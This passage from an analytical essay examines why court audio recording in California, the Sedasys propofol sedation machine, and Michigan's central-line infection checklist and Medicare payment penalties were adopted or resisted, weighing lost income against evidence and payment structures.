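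In 1986, California began a pilot of audio recording in its superior courts, the state's main trial courts, and eventually allowed recorders in up to 75 courtrooms. According to *A Day Without a Court Reporter*, the Judicial Council, which makes policy for the state's courts, told the legislature that the pilot had succeeded. The Council wanted the power to record and its courts stood to save money, so its claim warrants as much caution as the reporters' objections. By 2026, Guerrero could also cite federal courts and many states, which commonly made their official record electronically, and California's own courts, which did so in minor cases.

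### The case for a person in the room

In statements to the state supreme court, several court reporters said that microphones miss some speakers, that long stretches of the recordings are unintelligible, and that the staff who should monitor the equipment have other duties. A stenographer can also interrupt when two people talk at once or ask a witness to repeat an answer, which a typist working from the recording a week later can't do.

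In the federal trial, the tape failed to settle 62 of the 744 differences that judges and lawyers thought important, or about 8%, because the speech was ambiguous or the sound was poor. Six of the 62 involved people talking over each other, five involved a witness with a heavy accent, and ten involved a badly placed microphone. Even these few failures matter because a single lost answer can decide an appeal.

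A microphone on a lawyer's table can also pick up whispered advice to a client. Staff in one of the federal courtrooms raised this privacy concern early in the test and switched off the microphones on the lawyers' tables. They turned them back on after the Center sent microphone stands with a button that cut the sound while a lawyer held it down.

These complaints are decent reasons to prefer a good stenographer when one is available, and the 1983 figures date from the cassette era, so they are a poor guide to which method is more accurate now. But in California the usual alternative to a recording had become no record at all, and none of the complaints is a reason to prefer that.

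### How California kept its ban

In 1992 the Judicial Council sponsored a bill to let courts continue recording after the pilot ended. The Assembly Judiciary Committee rejected it, according to the California Court of Appeal's *California Court Reporters Ass'n v. Judicial Council*. By then the Los Angeles court was recording in more courtrooms than the 35 the pilot had allotted it. In February 1993 the county's court reporters' association and a county employees' union sued to stop the recording. The Los Angeles court responded that recording was cheaper and that it did not have enough reporters.

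The reporters lost that case on appeal in January 1995. Justice Dibiaso (1995), in *Los Angeles County Court Reporters Assn. v. Superior Court*, held that the law required a stenographer in an ordinary civil case only when the judge or one of the parties asked for one. If nobody asked, the court could record the proceedings. He refused to decide what anyone could use the recording for, so the ruling was of little help to a litigant who wanted to appeal.

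Later that year the reporters won a more important case. The Judicial Council had responded to the failure of its bill by writing its own rules to allow recording, and the state reporters' association sued. The appeal court ruled that the Council had exceeded its powers by acting without the legislature, as Reardon (1997) recalled in *California Court Reporters Assn. v. Judicial Council of California* when the dispute returned to court. After that, only the legislature could give the courts a general power to record.

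Section 69957 of California's Government Code lets a court record misdemeanors, minor infractions and civil cases over smaller sums when no court reporter is available. In every other kind of case, it forbids using recording to make even an unofficial record. The ban covers divorce, child custody, restraining orders, eviction disputes over larger sums, and workplace discrimination claims.

Court reporters' lobbying has helped slow or limit the spread of recording, according to the Daily Journal's *Attorneys say it's time court intervenes on court reporters*. One reform bill tried to limit how much income they would lose to recording. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 662 (Rubio)*, the bill would have let courts record any civil case, but only after making "every effort" to hire a reporter, and would have given certified reporters the first chance to type the transcript.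 Reporters would have kept many of their page fees, though fewer hearings would have needed them in the room. The ban was still in place in 2026.

### A million hearings without a record

After budget cuts, many California courts stopped supplying court reporters for ordinary civil cases, and litigants who could afford to hired their own. In *Jameson v. Desta* (2018), the state supreme court ruled that a court with such a policy had to provide a reporter, on request, to litigants too poor to pay for one. Courts often failed to do so. A litigant who had asked for a reporter might arrive to find none, and then had to choose between a hearing with no record and a delay, sometimes of months, which could be dangerous for someone seeking protection from a violent partner.

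The California Access to Justice Commission estimates that in the year to March 2024, courts held more than a million civil, family and probate hearings, over 70% of the total, without providing any way to make an official transcript. Los Angeles courts alone counted 332,000 hearings without a record in 2023, although nearly all their courtrooms already had recording equipment.

In September 2024 Samantha Jessner, the presiding judge in Los Angeles, allowed electronic recording of hearings about fundamental rights, such as child custody, when no court reporter was available and a party could not hire one. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. County's top judge clears way for electronic recording in courts* (2024) reports her view that applying the ban on recording to such people violated the state and federal constitutions. Courts in Santa Clara and Contra Costa counties issued similar orders within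 months.

Court reporters replied that the courts were trying to force through "potentially faulty and inadequate" technology while other counties were successfully hiring reporters, according to the Daily Journal's *LA Superior Court to allow electronic recordings*. They also pointed out that training courses were full and that voice writing, in which a reporter repeats what people say into a mask or microphone, takes much less time to learn than shorthand. In 2025 the legislature considered AB 882, a bill that would have made courts revoke their recording orders under certain conditions and hire every certified reporter who applied. The Judicial Council of California (2025) opposed it as interference in how courts are run.

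### The 2026 decision

In December 2024 the Family Violence Appellate Project and Bay Area Legal Aid, a provider of free legal services, sued the courts of Los Angeles, Santa Clara, Contra Costa and San Diego counties directly in the state supreme court. The four courts did not dispute the facts. They wanted a ruling that they were allowed to record, but opposed one that would require them to.

On August 10, 2026, all seven justices sided with the two charities. If a litigant asks for a record and cannot afford a private reporter, the court must provide an official reporter or, if none is available, record the hearing. The ruling goes further than the 2024 orders because it covers every kind of civil case. It also reaches people well above the poverty line, since many who can pay ordinary court fees cannot afford a private reporter. The three courts that had begun recording had to widen their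 policies, and San Diego, which had issued no such order, had to provide a way to make a record.

The justices left section 69957 in force but made an exception for poor people who have no other way to get a record. They relied on the *in forma pauperis* doctrine, an old common-law power that lets judges excuse poor people from rules that would shut them out of court. California judges had already used it to waive fees and bonds that statutes seemed to require. Guerrero read the exception into section 69957 because the statute does not mention people without another way to get a record. The ban still applies whenever a court can supply a reporter, and the ruling did not help people who can afford a private one.

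She also warned the legislature against removing the exception. The justices would have "serious doubts" that the state constitution allowed it, because the power to keep courts open to the poor may belong to the courts. At the Lectern's *Supreme Court creates exception to statute prohibiting most electronic recording* (2026), an analysis by appellate lawyers, points out that the court still has not settled when a poor litigant can have a recording transcribed for free.

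### How much the money explains

Lost income explains the reporters' opposition well. Recording threatened their salaries, and also their page fees unless a law reserved the typing of transcripts for them. Few other people had reason to follow the issue closely, which fits Olson's account of small groups.

It is harder to show that the legislature also kept the ban to protect court reporters' income. Doubts about accuracy may have mattered in 1992, when the older Los Angeles study was still available. Those doubts cannot justify the ban's later effects, because it applied even where the alternative was no record, and because California accepted recordings in misdemeanor cases, which can end in jail. Legislators may have believed, as the reporters argued, that courts would hire more people if they had no substitute. Keeping the ban for that reason would also protect reporters' jobs, so the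 two motives are difficult to separate.

Federal court reporters faced the same threat and fought recording just as hard, but a national study went against them. They lost because Congress had left the decision to federal judges, whose courts paid the reporters' salaries. In California, the legislature kept the decision. The difference suggests that people who would lose income to a new method can delay it only when they can influence whoever decides.

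The revenue explanation is weaker for the years of shortage. Reporters lose no fees when a court records a hearing that no reporter would have attended, for a litigant who could not have paid for one. Recording these hearings instead threatened reporters' bargaining position, because a court with a working recorder has less need to raise pay or recruit. The 2026 exception covers almost exactly these hearings and does not affect reporters' private work for paying litigants.

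The shortage also explains why the supreme court stepped in when it did. Judges cannot set a statute aside just because a cheaper method exists, as Peck could not order the city in *Hyles* to use the software he thought better. While courts supplied reporters, few litigants could say that the ban had deprived them of an appeal. Once the courts stopped, and then failed to do what *Jameson* required, thousands could say so every day. The forty-year argument about accuracy played little part in the decision. Guerrero declined to compare the two methods and observed that a recording was "better than no record at all".

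## A machine for sedating colonoscopy patients

Sedasys was a machine that sedated patients with propofol while a doctor used a flexible camera to examine their colon (a colonoscopy) or their throat and stomach (an upper endoscopy). A nurse ran it on the doctor's orders, with no anaesthetist in the room. Johnson & Johnson began work on it in 2000, supplied it to a few American hospitals from 2014, and withdrew it in March 2016. Anaesthetists stood to lose fees and opposed the machine, but they did not decide whether hospitals bought it.

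### Who may give propofol

American gastroenterologists usually had patients sedated in one of two ways. A nurse could inject midazolam and an opioid such as fentanyl on the gastroenterologist's orders, but midazolam wears off slowly. Or an anaesthetist, either a specialist doctor (an anaesthesiologist) or a specially trained nurse, could give propofol, which acts and wears off quickly.

Propofol can quickly take a patient from sedation into general anaesthesia, and no drug reverses its effect. The professional bodies of both kinds of anaesthetist warned of these risks in a statement described in Relias Media's *Joint statement addresses propofol administration*. Because of these risks, the drug's label restricts its use to people who are trained in general anaesthesia and are not also carrying out the examination.

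In 2005 the American College of Gastroenterology asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices, to remove that restriction. The American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA), a doctors' association, opposed the request. The witnesses for keeping the restriction included the chief executive of a company that supplied anaesthesia services to clinics, according to the ASA's *ASA Testifies Before FDA on Safe Use of Propofol* (2005). The FDA rejected the request in August 2010. The ASA's *FDA Upholds ASA Stance on Safe Use of Propofol* (2010) reports that the FDA thought the risks justified the extra cost of an anaesthetist. Sedasys offered gastroenterologists another way to use the drug.

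### How the machine worked

The doctor chose a dose rate, which at the start could not exceed 75 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute, or 6 milligrams a minute for an 80 kg patient. The machine calculated a first dose, gave it over three minutes, and then continued at the chosen rate. Staff had to wait three minutes between increases in the rate. If the patient was briefly uncomfortable, staff could press a button to give a small extra dose, 20 milligrams for the same patient, but only once every 90 seconds.

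The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2013) describes the safeguards. The machine tracked blood oxygen, breathing, heart rate and blood pressure. It tested alertness by using a voice and a vibration to prompt the patient to squeeze a handset, and it limited dose increases based on the response. If blood oxygen fell below 96%, it supplied more oxygen. At 92% it sounded an alarm, paused the propofol, and restarted it at a lower rate once the patient recovered. If oxygen fell much further or the patient stopped breathing, it cut off the drug until someone restarted it by hand.

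The machine could lower the dose or stop it, but only a person could raise it. Staff could also give the extra dose during an alarm, although the machine displayed a warning if the alarm concerned oxygen or breathing.

### What the trial compared

Johnson & Johnson's subsidiary Ethicon Endo-Surgery tested Sedasys in a trial of 1,000 patients at eight American centres in 2007. It randomly assigned each patient to receive either propofol from the machine or the centre's usual combination of midazolam and an opioid. In both groups, a nurse without training in general anaesthesia gave the drugs under a gastroenterologist's direction.

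The main outcome was a score combining how often, how far and for how long a patient's blood oxygen fell below 90%. For example, twenty seconds at 85% would score 5 × 20 = 100. Among colonoscopy patients, the average was 17.8 with Sedasys and 98.8 with the older drugs. Two centres had much worse scores than the rest in both groups, but the difference remained when they were excluded. Among upper endoscopy patients, the averages were 38.6 and 60.2, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

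| | Sedasys | Midazolam and opioid |
|---|---|---|
| *Colonoscopy patients* | | |
| Blood oxygen below 90% for over 15 seconds | 5% | 15% |
| Pause in breathing of over 30 seconds | 35% | 33% |
| Average recovery time | 2.7 minutes | 6.3 minutes |
| Doctors' satisfaction, out of 100 | 92.4 | 75.8 |
| Patients' satisfaction, out of 100 | 92.5 | 90.5 |
| *All patients* | | |
| Deeper sedation than intended | 2.4% | 1.0% |

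Pauses in breathing were about equally common in both groups, but patients on Sedasys had far less trouble with low oxygen. One likely reason is that the machine automatically raised the oxygen supply from 2 litres a minute to 8 or more. The trial required at least 2 litres a minute for the other group. Extra oxygen benefits patients, but a clinic could supply it without buying the machine.

The trial's main weakness was its comparator. It showed that a gastroenterologist's team could do better with Sedasys than with midazolam, at least in colonoscopy, but not that the team could give propofol as safely as an anaesthetist. An insurer would want to know this before it stopped paying for an anaesthetist.

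### The anaesthesiologists' objections and FDA's decision

In May 2009 an FDA advisory panel on anaesthesia and breathing devices voted 8–2 to recommend approving the machine with conditions. The American Society of Anesthesiologists had argued against it at the meeting. *ASA Responds to FDA's Rejection of Johnson & Johnson's Computer-Assisted Anesthesia Device*, in Becker's Hospital Review, lists the society's concerns: too little safety data, limits in how the machine measured oxygen and exhaled carbon dioxide, and the machine's inability to prevent or manage loss of consciousness.

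The complaint about safety data was fair. None of the 496 patients assigned to Sedasys died or was admitted to hospital. But by a common rule of thumb, if something never happens in *n* cases, its true rate could still be as high as 3/*n*. For 496 patients that is a rate of about 1 in 165, which would be far too high for a routine screening test. The complaint about measurement looks weaker, because the FDA found that the monitors met recognised standards.

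Loss of consciousness was the most serious issue. Twelve patients on Sedasys became more deeply sedated than intended, compared with five on the older drugs. FDA's *SEDASYS Computer-Assisted Personalized Sedation System* (2011) reports that five of the Sedasys patients and one of the others reached general anaesthesia. The numbers are small enough that the difference could be due to chance, but the anaesthesiologists' account of propofol would predict a difference in this direction. Ethicon replied that the five episodes were brief and that none of those patients stopped breathing or ran low on oxygen.

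FDA refused approval in February 2010. It judged the machine unsafe when used by people without training in general anaesthesia, and found that nobody had tested whether Ethicon's proposed training would make up for the lack. It also wanted the machine compared with propofol given by people trained in general anaesthesia. According to Becker's ASC Review's *Johnson & Johnson and FDA Clash Over Rejection of Sedative*, the company said that FDA had never raised this comparison before the refusal. If so, the company had good reason to be annoyed, although the missing comparison still mattered.

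Ethicon appealed in March 2010. FDA agreed to a review by outside experts and scheduled a hearing for December 2011. Ethicon then dropped the appeal because FDA had offered to reconsider the application itself, as FDAnews' *Ethicon Drops Sedasys PMA Appeal As FDA Agrees to “Expeditious” Review* (2011) reports.

The machine was approved on May 3, 2013, for adults who were healthy or had only mild illness. The person managing the sedation had to complete special training and do nothing else during the procedure. An anaesthetist also had to be on site, ready to help in an emergency.

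Anaesthesiologists had lobbied against Sedasys for years, according to the Americus Times-Recorder's *Sedation device could replace doctors* (2015). When approval looked likely, their society pressed for restrictive guidelines instead. Either a wish to protect their fees or sincere fear for patients could explain this. FDA staff, who earned no anaesthesia fees, drew similar conclusions from the trial. Lobbying may have contributed to the three-year delay, but the evidence gave FDA sufficient grounds for it.

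### Results at a Seattle hospital

Virginia Mason Medical Center in Seattle was the first American hospital to use Sedasys routinely. *One year experience with computer-assisted propofol sedation for colonoscopy* (Lin, La Selva and colleagues, 2017) describes 2,677 colonoscopies there in the year from September 2014. Patients spent an average of 31 minutes in the recovery room, compared with 45.6 minutes for those given midazolam and fentanyl the year before. The share who were fully awake when they arrived there was 83%, up from 49%.

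Two patients briefly needed air from a mask. In one case the doctor called an anaesthesiologist, but the patient recovered without their help. No patient needed emergency intubation or suffered permanent injury because of the sedation. By the rule of thumb, the highest plausible rate of such harm is about 1 in 900. That is much more reassuring than the trial, but it doesn't rule out rare disasters.

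Five of the study's fourteen authors had consulted for Sedasys, and the study had no complication figures for the earlier patients. Like the trial, it compared the machine with the older drugs, so the question about anaesthetists remained open. Two of the authors worked in the hospital's anaesthesia department, so at least some anaesthetists were willing to help with the method.

### Who would have saved money

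The usual figures make Sedasys look much cheaper than an anaesthetist. *The Sinking of Sedasys*, an article the nurses' association AORN published soon after the withdrawal, puts the machine's cost at $150 to $200 a procedure and an anaesthetist's fee at $600 to $2,000. The Americus Times-Recorder cites an estimate that Americans spent $1.1 billion on anaesthesia for colonoscopies in 2009. The FDA allowed Sedasys only for low-risk patients, and Lin and colleagues put the cost of having anaesthesiologists give propofol for low-risk endoscopies at hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

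Anaesthetists had a lot of income at stake, and the amount was growing because propofol had become much more common in routine endoscopy. How much any one of them stood to lose depended on what other work was available. An anaesthetist with more work than time could give up colonoscopies and lose little. At ProMedica Toledo Hospital in Ohio, for example, the gastroenterologist using Sedasys had trouble finding an anaesthesiologist at all.

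The savings would have gone mainly to whoever paid the anaesthetist. Carl Noback, medical director of an anaesthesia services company, told AORN that the doctor and the clinic typically received a set payment covering the procedure, drugs, equipment and supplies, while an anaesthetist billed separately.

| Method | What the clinic paid out of its set payment | Separate anaesthesia fee |
|---|---|---|
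| Midazolam and opioid | Drugs and ordinary supplies | None |
| Propofol from an anaesthetist | Drugs and ordinary supplies | $600 to $2,000 |
| Propofol from Sedasys | $150 to $200, plus the machine | None |

A clinic that switched from an anaesthetist to Sedasys would have saved the insurer at least $600 a procedure and received none of the savings. Its own costs would have risen by up to $200 a procedure, not counting the machine, which could cost up to $200,000. At that price, spread over 5,000 procedures, the machine would add another $40 to each.

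Faster recovery offset some of the cost. Virginia Mason cut overtime in its recovery room by 32%, which saved over $14,000 a month. But supplies for its 2,677 colonoscopies, at $150 per procedure, would have cost more than $33,000 a month. The machine could still pay for itself if the clinic used the time saved to treat more people. An administrator in Toledo hoped to add two or three procedures to the 15 each room did a day, which only works if enough patients are waiting.

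For some practices, buying Sedasys would have meant losing income as well as paying for supplies. Lin and colleagues write of "significant financial incentives" for endoscopy practices to keep anaesthetists giving the propofol. For instance, a gastroenterology practice that employs its own anaesthetists can collect their fees. It is unclear how many practices were in this position. The revenue explanation fits those practices very well, because the doctors choosing the equipment would themselves have lost the fees.

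### Why approval did not bring adoption

The FDA's approval permitted the use of Sedasys, as Judge Peck's approval had for document-sorting software, but it didn't change the payments. By May 2015, two years later, only four American hospitals were using Sedasys.

Loma Linda University Medical Center in California was one of them. It first used Sedasys for every colonoscopy patient who met the FDA's criteria, but found that the disposable parts cost more and the machine took longer to set up. It then restricted Sedasys to patients who were hard to sedate with the older drugs. Michael Volk, its head of gastroenterology, thought the machine improved safety and satisfaction for those patients but noted that it brought no additional payment. Loma Linda had already bought the machine and trained people to use it, so opposition from anaesthetists is unlikely to be why it cut back.

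At Virginia Mason and Toledo, which both adopted Sedasys, it mostly replaced midazolam rather than anaesthetists. Clinics already using midazolam paid more with Sedasys, though they got a better sedative. The large savings in the headlines required clinics to give up anaesthetists, and the clinics that used anaesthetists had the least financial reason to change.

The machine also had limits unrelated to money. Two anaesthesiologists, Mahmoud and Mason (2018), in *Recent advances in intravenous anesthesia and anesthetics*, blame its failure on its inability to raise the dose automatically, a dosing schedule too slow for quick upper endoscopies, and FDA's restriction to moderate sedation. HealthLeaders' *Anesthesia Meets Automation* (2015) reports that more patients and gastroenterologists were choosing deep sedation, which Sedasys could not offer. Virginia Mason's doctors completed 98.8% of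 their colonoscopies with it, so moderate sedation was usually enough for the procedure. But a clinic whose patients expected to be fully asleep could reasonably prefer an anaesthetist.

The staffing rule made matters worse, because a clinic with no anaesthetist could not use Sedasys, and a clinic that had one could ask that person to give the propofol and bill for it. One anaesthetist could in principle stand by for several rooms, which would save some labour, but clinics would still need one there.

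FDA had offered Ethicon a way to lift the rule, which required two studies. The larger would follow 7,430 patients and have to show that anaesthetists almost never had to step in. The smaller would check that staff responded to every alarm. Virginia Mason alone used the machine more than 8,000 times, so enrolling enough patients was feasible. FDA's list of required studies now shows both as terminated.

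Fear of lawsuits may have put off other buyers. William Landess, a nurse anaesthetist who ran anaesthesia services for a South Carolina hospital group, told AORN that some clinics wanted to use Sedasys without an anaesthetist, contrary to the label. He suspected that most did not want that much liability. ICIJ's *Recall of Device Recall SEDASYS*, an entry in an investigative journalists' database, also lists a safety recall in May 2015, in FDA's most serious class. Ethicon denied that it withdrew the machine even partly because of safety.

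Gapinski reports in *Ethicon Pulling Sedasys Anesthesia System* that Johnson & Johnson was reorganising its medical device business at the time and planning to cut about 3,000 jobs. This helps to explain why the company gave up within two years rather than waiting for sales to improve, but not why sales were poor to begin with.

The best single explanation for the poor sales of Sedasys is that clinics had to pay for it while insurers got the savings. This would have discouraged clinics even if no anaesthetist had objected, so the explanation differs somewhat from the one suggested by newspaper stories about replacing anaesthesiologists. The staffing rule and the demand for deep sedation also mattered.

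A change in payment could have tested this. If an insurer paid one price for a colonoscopy, including $600 for sedation, a clinic that spent $200 on Sedasys would keep the other $400. Lin and colleagues expected such payments to make propofol without an anaesthetist more attractive, but Johnson & Johnson withdrew the machine before they became normal.

### Sedation after Sedasys

Towards the end of 2016, Virginia Mason's nurses began giving propofol with ordinary hospital infusion pumps instead of going back to midazolam. They followed the dosing and safety rules they had used with Sedasys. A later study, *Nurse-Administered Propofol Continuous Infusion Sedation*, found that patients and staff were generally more satisfied with this method than with either Sedasys or the older drugs. Four patients briefly needed a mask, and none had a serious complication from the sedation.

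The hospital had kept most of the benefit without the machine or its expensive disposable parts, but it had given up the legal protection of an approved device, since propofol's label still called for training in general anaesthesia. Lin and colleagues list that label, insurers' rules, hospital credentialing and fear of lawsuits as the main barriers to letting nurses give the drug elsewhere.

No machine like Sedasys appears to be in routine use in American endoscopy in 2026. Work on automatic dosing has continued in general anaesthesia, where an anaesthetist stays in charge. HospiMedica's *Advanced AI Systems Could Assist Anesthesiologists in Operating Room* (2022) describes a program from MIT and Massachusetts General Hospital that learned to adjust propofol doses to keep patients unconscious.

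Mahmoud and Mason describe pumps that calculate how much of a drug has built up in the body and adjust the flow to match. By 2018 these pumps were routine in many countries, but not in the United States. They assist anaesthetists rather than replace them, so a threat to anaesthetists' fees is unlikely to explain the difference.

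## Hospital infections and complications that hospitals were paid to treat

An American hospital can earn more from a surgical patient who develops an infection than from one who doesn't, because insurers pay for at least some of the extra treatment. If revenue explains why safety methods go unadopted, such a hospital should be slow to prevent infections. In 2004, however, most of Michigan's intensive care units adopted a cheap set of precautions that probably prevented hundreds of infections a year. Medicare, the federal insurance scheme mainly for people aged 65 and over, later stopped paying extra for some of these infections, and then began to penalise the hospitals with the worst records. Most studies found that neither change had much effect.

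### How a complication can pay

Whether a hospital profits from a complication depends on which costs it counts. Contribution margin is the revenue from a patient minus variable costs, such as drugs and dressings, which the hospital incurs only because it treats that patient. Total margin also subtracts a share of fixed costs, such as buildings, which the hospital would incur anyway. Suppose a complication brings in another $20,000 and adds $12,000 in variable costs, and the accountants assign the patient another $10,000 of fixed costs for the longer stay. The contribution margin rises by $8,000, while the total margin falls by $2,000. If the bed would otherwise have been empty, the hospital is $8,000 better off.

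*Relationship between occurrence of surgical complications and hospital finances* (Eappen et al., 2013) calculates both margins for a nonprofit system of twelve hospitals in the southern United States. It covers all 34,256 surgical inpatients discharged in 2010, of whom 1,820 (5.3%) had at least one of the ten major complications studied.

| Average margin per patient | No complication | Complication | Difference |
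|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution margin, private insurance | $16,936 | $55,953 | +$39,017 |
| Contribution margin, Medicare | $1,880 | $3,629 | +$1,749 |
| Contribution margin, all patients | $7,642 | $15,726 | +$8,084 |
| Total margin, all patients | $1,013 | −$6,422 | −$7,435 |

Complications lowered the contribution margin for self-paying patients and those on Medicaid, the public scheme for people with low incomes, but these two groups made up only about a tenth of the patients.

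The authors thought managers usually look at contribution margin. In a passage quoted by Cardiovascular Business, they argued that most American hospitals have substantial unused capacity and so benefit from any patient with a positive contribution margin. In a full hospital, however, a patient with a complication occupies a bed that someone else could use. A privately insured patient with a complication brought in 3.3 times the margin of one without, so a full hospital would gain only if the stay was less than 3.3 times as long. For a Medicare patient, the break-even point is 1.9 times.

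The result also depends on how insurers pay. *From morbidity reduction to cost-effectiveness*, a study of liver surgery, found that a hospital received more for patients with severe complications (€23,901, compared with €16,905 for patients with none) but spent so much more on them that its profit fell by a median of €6,640.

None of this shows that anybody let patients come to harm for money. Eappen and colleagues compared bills with costs, which don't show what managers knew or intended. According to the health policy blogger Joe Paduda (2013), in *Screw up and get paid more*, they wrote that they had no evidence of hospitals neglecting complications and did not believe that hospitals did. The $39,017 also doesn't measure what a hospital would lose by preventing a complication, because patients who suffer complications are often sicker to begin with, and many would have needed more treatment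 anyway.

### The checklist

A central line is a tube that runs through a large vein to a point at or near the heart. Doctors use it to give drugs and fluids to very ill patients, and bacteria that enter along it go straight into the blood. Pronovost, Needham and colleagues (2006), in *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU*, put the toll in American intensive care units at about 80,000 infections and up to 28,000 deaths a year. They asked staff to do five things:

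1. Wash their hands, which otherwise carry bacteria to the line.
2. Use full barriers while inserting the line: a cap, mask, sterile gown and gloves for the doctor and a large sterile drape over the patient.
3. Clean the patient's skin with chlorhexidine, an antiseptic.
4. Avoid the femoral vein in the groin if possible, because the skin there is hard to keep clean.
5. Remove the line as soon as the patient no longer needs it, since every extra day is another chance of infection.

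The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) already recommended all five. The new part was a system for making sure people did them. Each unit kept the supplies together on one cart. Staff went through a checklist when a doctor inserted a line, and they stopped any doctor who skipped a step, except in an emergency. Every day the team discussed which lines could come out, and every month it saw its own infection count.

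When the Michigan project began, only 13 of the 67 hospitals included chlorhexidine, the recommended antiseptic, in the central-line kits in their intensive care units. In April 2004 the researchers wrote to the hospitals' chief executives with the evidence and asked them to stock it. Six weeks later, 43 of the hospitals had it on their central-line carts. These hospitals had already agreed to take part in the project, so they were receptive. But insurers had not changed what they paid for infections, and a letter would probably not have persuaded a hospital that was holding back to protect its income. More likely, senior managers had not got round to stocking it.

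### What happened in Michigan

The project, called Keystone ICU, invited every Michigan hospital with an adult intensive care unit. Data came from 103 units, including some at five hospitals in other states that belonged to a Michigan-based chain. Pronovost and colleagues calculated that the participating units had 85% of the state's intensive care beds.

They measured infections per 1,000 catheter-days, with one catheter-day being one patient with a central line for one day. The average rate fell from 7.7 before the project to 1.4 sixteen to eighteen months after a unit adopted the precautions. The median fell from 2.7 to zero within three months, but the median unit had only about two infections in three months to begin with, so a modest improvement or a little luck could bring it to none. A statistical model that allowed for differences between hospitals put the overall reduction at 66%.

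The project's main weakness is that it had no control group. Pronovost and colleagues would have had to make some units wait, but all the units wanted to start and to choose their own date. Forty units started too soon to collect baseline figures, and another eight did not report any. Nobody watched doctors insert the lines, so the researchers could not tell how closely staff followed the checklist. The units were also adopting other safety measures, including a daily sheet of goals for each patient and a programme to improve how staff dealt with risks. Some of the improvement may have come from the general attention to safety, or from staff reporting fewer of the infections that occurred.

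There are reasons to believe that much of the reduction was real. Hospital infection-control staff, who did not work for the intensive care units, counted the infections using the CDC's definition. In the 53 units with complete figures, the estimated reduction was even larger, at 85%. Pronovost and colleagues add that infections did not fall nearly as much outside Michigan over the same period. A follow-up, *Sustaining reductions in catheter related bloodstream infections in Michigan intensive care units*, found that the lower rates lasted another eighteen months, though it too was observational.

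The federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality provided most of the money for this, the state's hospital association paid for meetings, and the hospitals contributed staff time. The low cost to the hospitals helps explain why so many joined, so it is unclear whether they would have done so without the grant.

It is hard to say whether preventing the infections cost the hospitals income. Before the project, the units were reporting 695 infections a year, and a 66% reduction would prevent about 459. If each infection had the same effect on contribution margin as the average complication in Eappen's hospitals, the 67 hospitals would each have lost about $55,000 a year. Measured by total margin, they would each have gained about $51,000 a year. These estimates are rough because they apply surgical accounts from one hospital system to intensive care in another state, but either amount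 is small for a hospital.

The hospital managers may not have known that any income was at stake, whereas the cutters in the Pakistani football factories knew exactly how much the new die would cost them. When Eappen and his co-authors published their figures, nine years after the Michigan units began, they still described the effect of complications on hospital finances as unclear. The nurses who enforced the checklist also had no stake in the hospital's margin.

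### Medicare stops paying extra

Medicare pays a hospital a set amount for each stay, based on the patient's diagnosis and treatment. A complication can move the patient into a better-paid category. From October 2008, Medicare ignored certain complications when it chose the category, unless the patient already had them on arrival. The list had grown to 14 conditions by 2021, when *Evaluation of Clinical and Economic Outcomes*, by Kim, White and colleagues, described the rule as still in force. The list includes objects that surgeons leave inside patients, blood clots after some orthopaedic operations, and infections from catheters.

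The October 2008 payment rule looks like the kind of test the revenue explanation needs, because it changed payment but left the method as it was. Lee and colleagues (2012), in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, used it as a test by comparing infection trends before and after the change at 398 hospitals that reported to the CDC's surveillance network. Infections from central lines and urinary catheters were already falling, and the rule made no difference to the trend, according to the blog post *Does pay for performance in HAI pay off?* (2012). The same was true of pneumonia in patients on ventilators, which the rule did not cover.

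Billing data showed a different pattern from Lee's figures. In *Impact of the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services hospital-acquired conditions policy*, Kawai, Calderwood and colleagues found that hospitals billed for fewer of the two catheter infections as soon as the rule took effect, but warned that this might reflect changes in coding practices. A hospital that gains nothing by recording an infection on the bill has less reason to record it and can stop overnight, whereas improving hygiene takes months. Lee's figures are the better guide to what happened to patients because they came from infection-control staff rather than bills.

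*Effect of Medicare's nonpayment for hospital-acquired conditions* (2015), a later study, was more favourable to the rule. It found that the trends for both kinds of catheter infection improved by about a tenth after 2008, while those for pressure sores and injuries from falls did not. It also noted that there is strong evidence on how to prevent catheter infections and much less for sores and falls. On this reading, money encourages hospitals to act, but only where they know what to do. However, the Michigan results came out in December 2006, and hospitals elsewhere could copy the checklist whatever Medicare paid. If they did, catheter infections would have improved faster than falls even without the rule.

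The rule was also a weak test because it barely affected hospitals' income. Patients who catch an infection in hospital are often very ill and have several other conditions that would each justify the higher payment, so they usually stay in the same payment category even if Medicare ignores the infection. The blog post cites Peter McNair's estimate that the rule would cost all American hospitals together about $1.1 million a year for six of the conditions it covered. With more than 3,000 hospitals, that is around $350 each, while Pronovost and colleagues put the cost of treating a single central-line infection at between $12,000 and $54,000.

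### A larger penalty

Since October 2014 Medicare has also run the Hospital-Acquired Condition Reduction Program. It scores each hospital on six measures. Five count infections, including those from central lines, and the sixth combines other complications such as pressure sores and bleeding after surgery. The quarter of hospitals with the worst scores lose 1% of their Medicare payments for the year. *Hospital-Acquired Condition Reduction Program*, a page by CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, lists exemptions for children's, psychiatric and small rural "critical access" hospitals, among others.

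*Evaluation of hospital-acquired conditions reduction program in surgical procedures* (Gai, 2025) puts the program's penalties at over $300 million a year, more than 270 times McNair's estimate for the 2008 rule. *A business case for diagnostic stewardship*, a guide from a group within the Society for Healthcare Epidemiology of America, estimates that a typical 200-bed hospital would lose between $200,000 and $600,000 a year. If the earlier rule failed only because its penalties were too small, this program should have worked better.

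Most evaluations have found that penalizing hospitals for hospital-acquired conditions did not improve safety. *Changes in hospital safety following penalties in the US Hospital Acquired Condition Reduction Program* (Sankaran, Sukul and colleagues, 2019) compared hospitals just over the line for one of the first penalties with hospitals just under it, which should be alike in most other ways. The penalty led to no significant change in complications, readmissions or deaths. However, both groups had reason to fear the next year's penalty, and if that fear made all of them improve, the comparison would miss it.

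Other researchers have looked for an effect of the whole programme. Sheetz and colleagues (2019) studied surgical patients in Michigan, where complications fell from 133.4 to 122.2 per 1,000 after Medicare announced the penalties. Complications that the programme did not target fell by more, so the penalties are unlikely to be the cause. Gai used national data to compare infections after colon surgery and abdominal hysterectomy, which count towards the score, with infections after other operations. He found no detectable effect, but his main figures cover only the first year of penalties and rely on billing codes, which often don't match the judgements of infection-control staff about who had an infection. When he used a narrower set of codes, infections after colon surgery did fall, by five to eight per 1,000 patients, but he distrusts that result because the narrower set leaves out many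 real infections.

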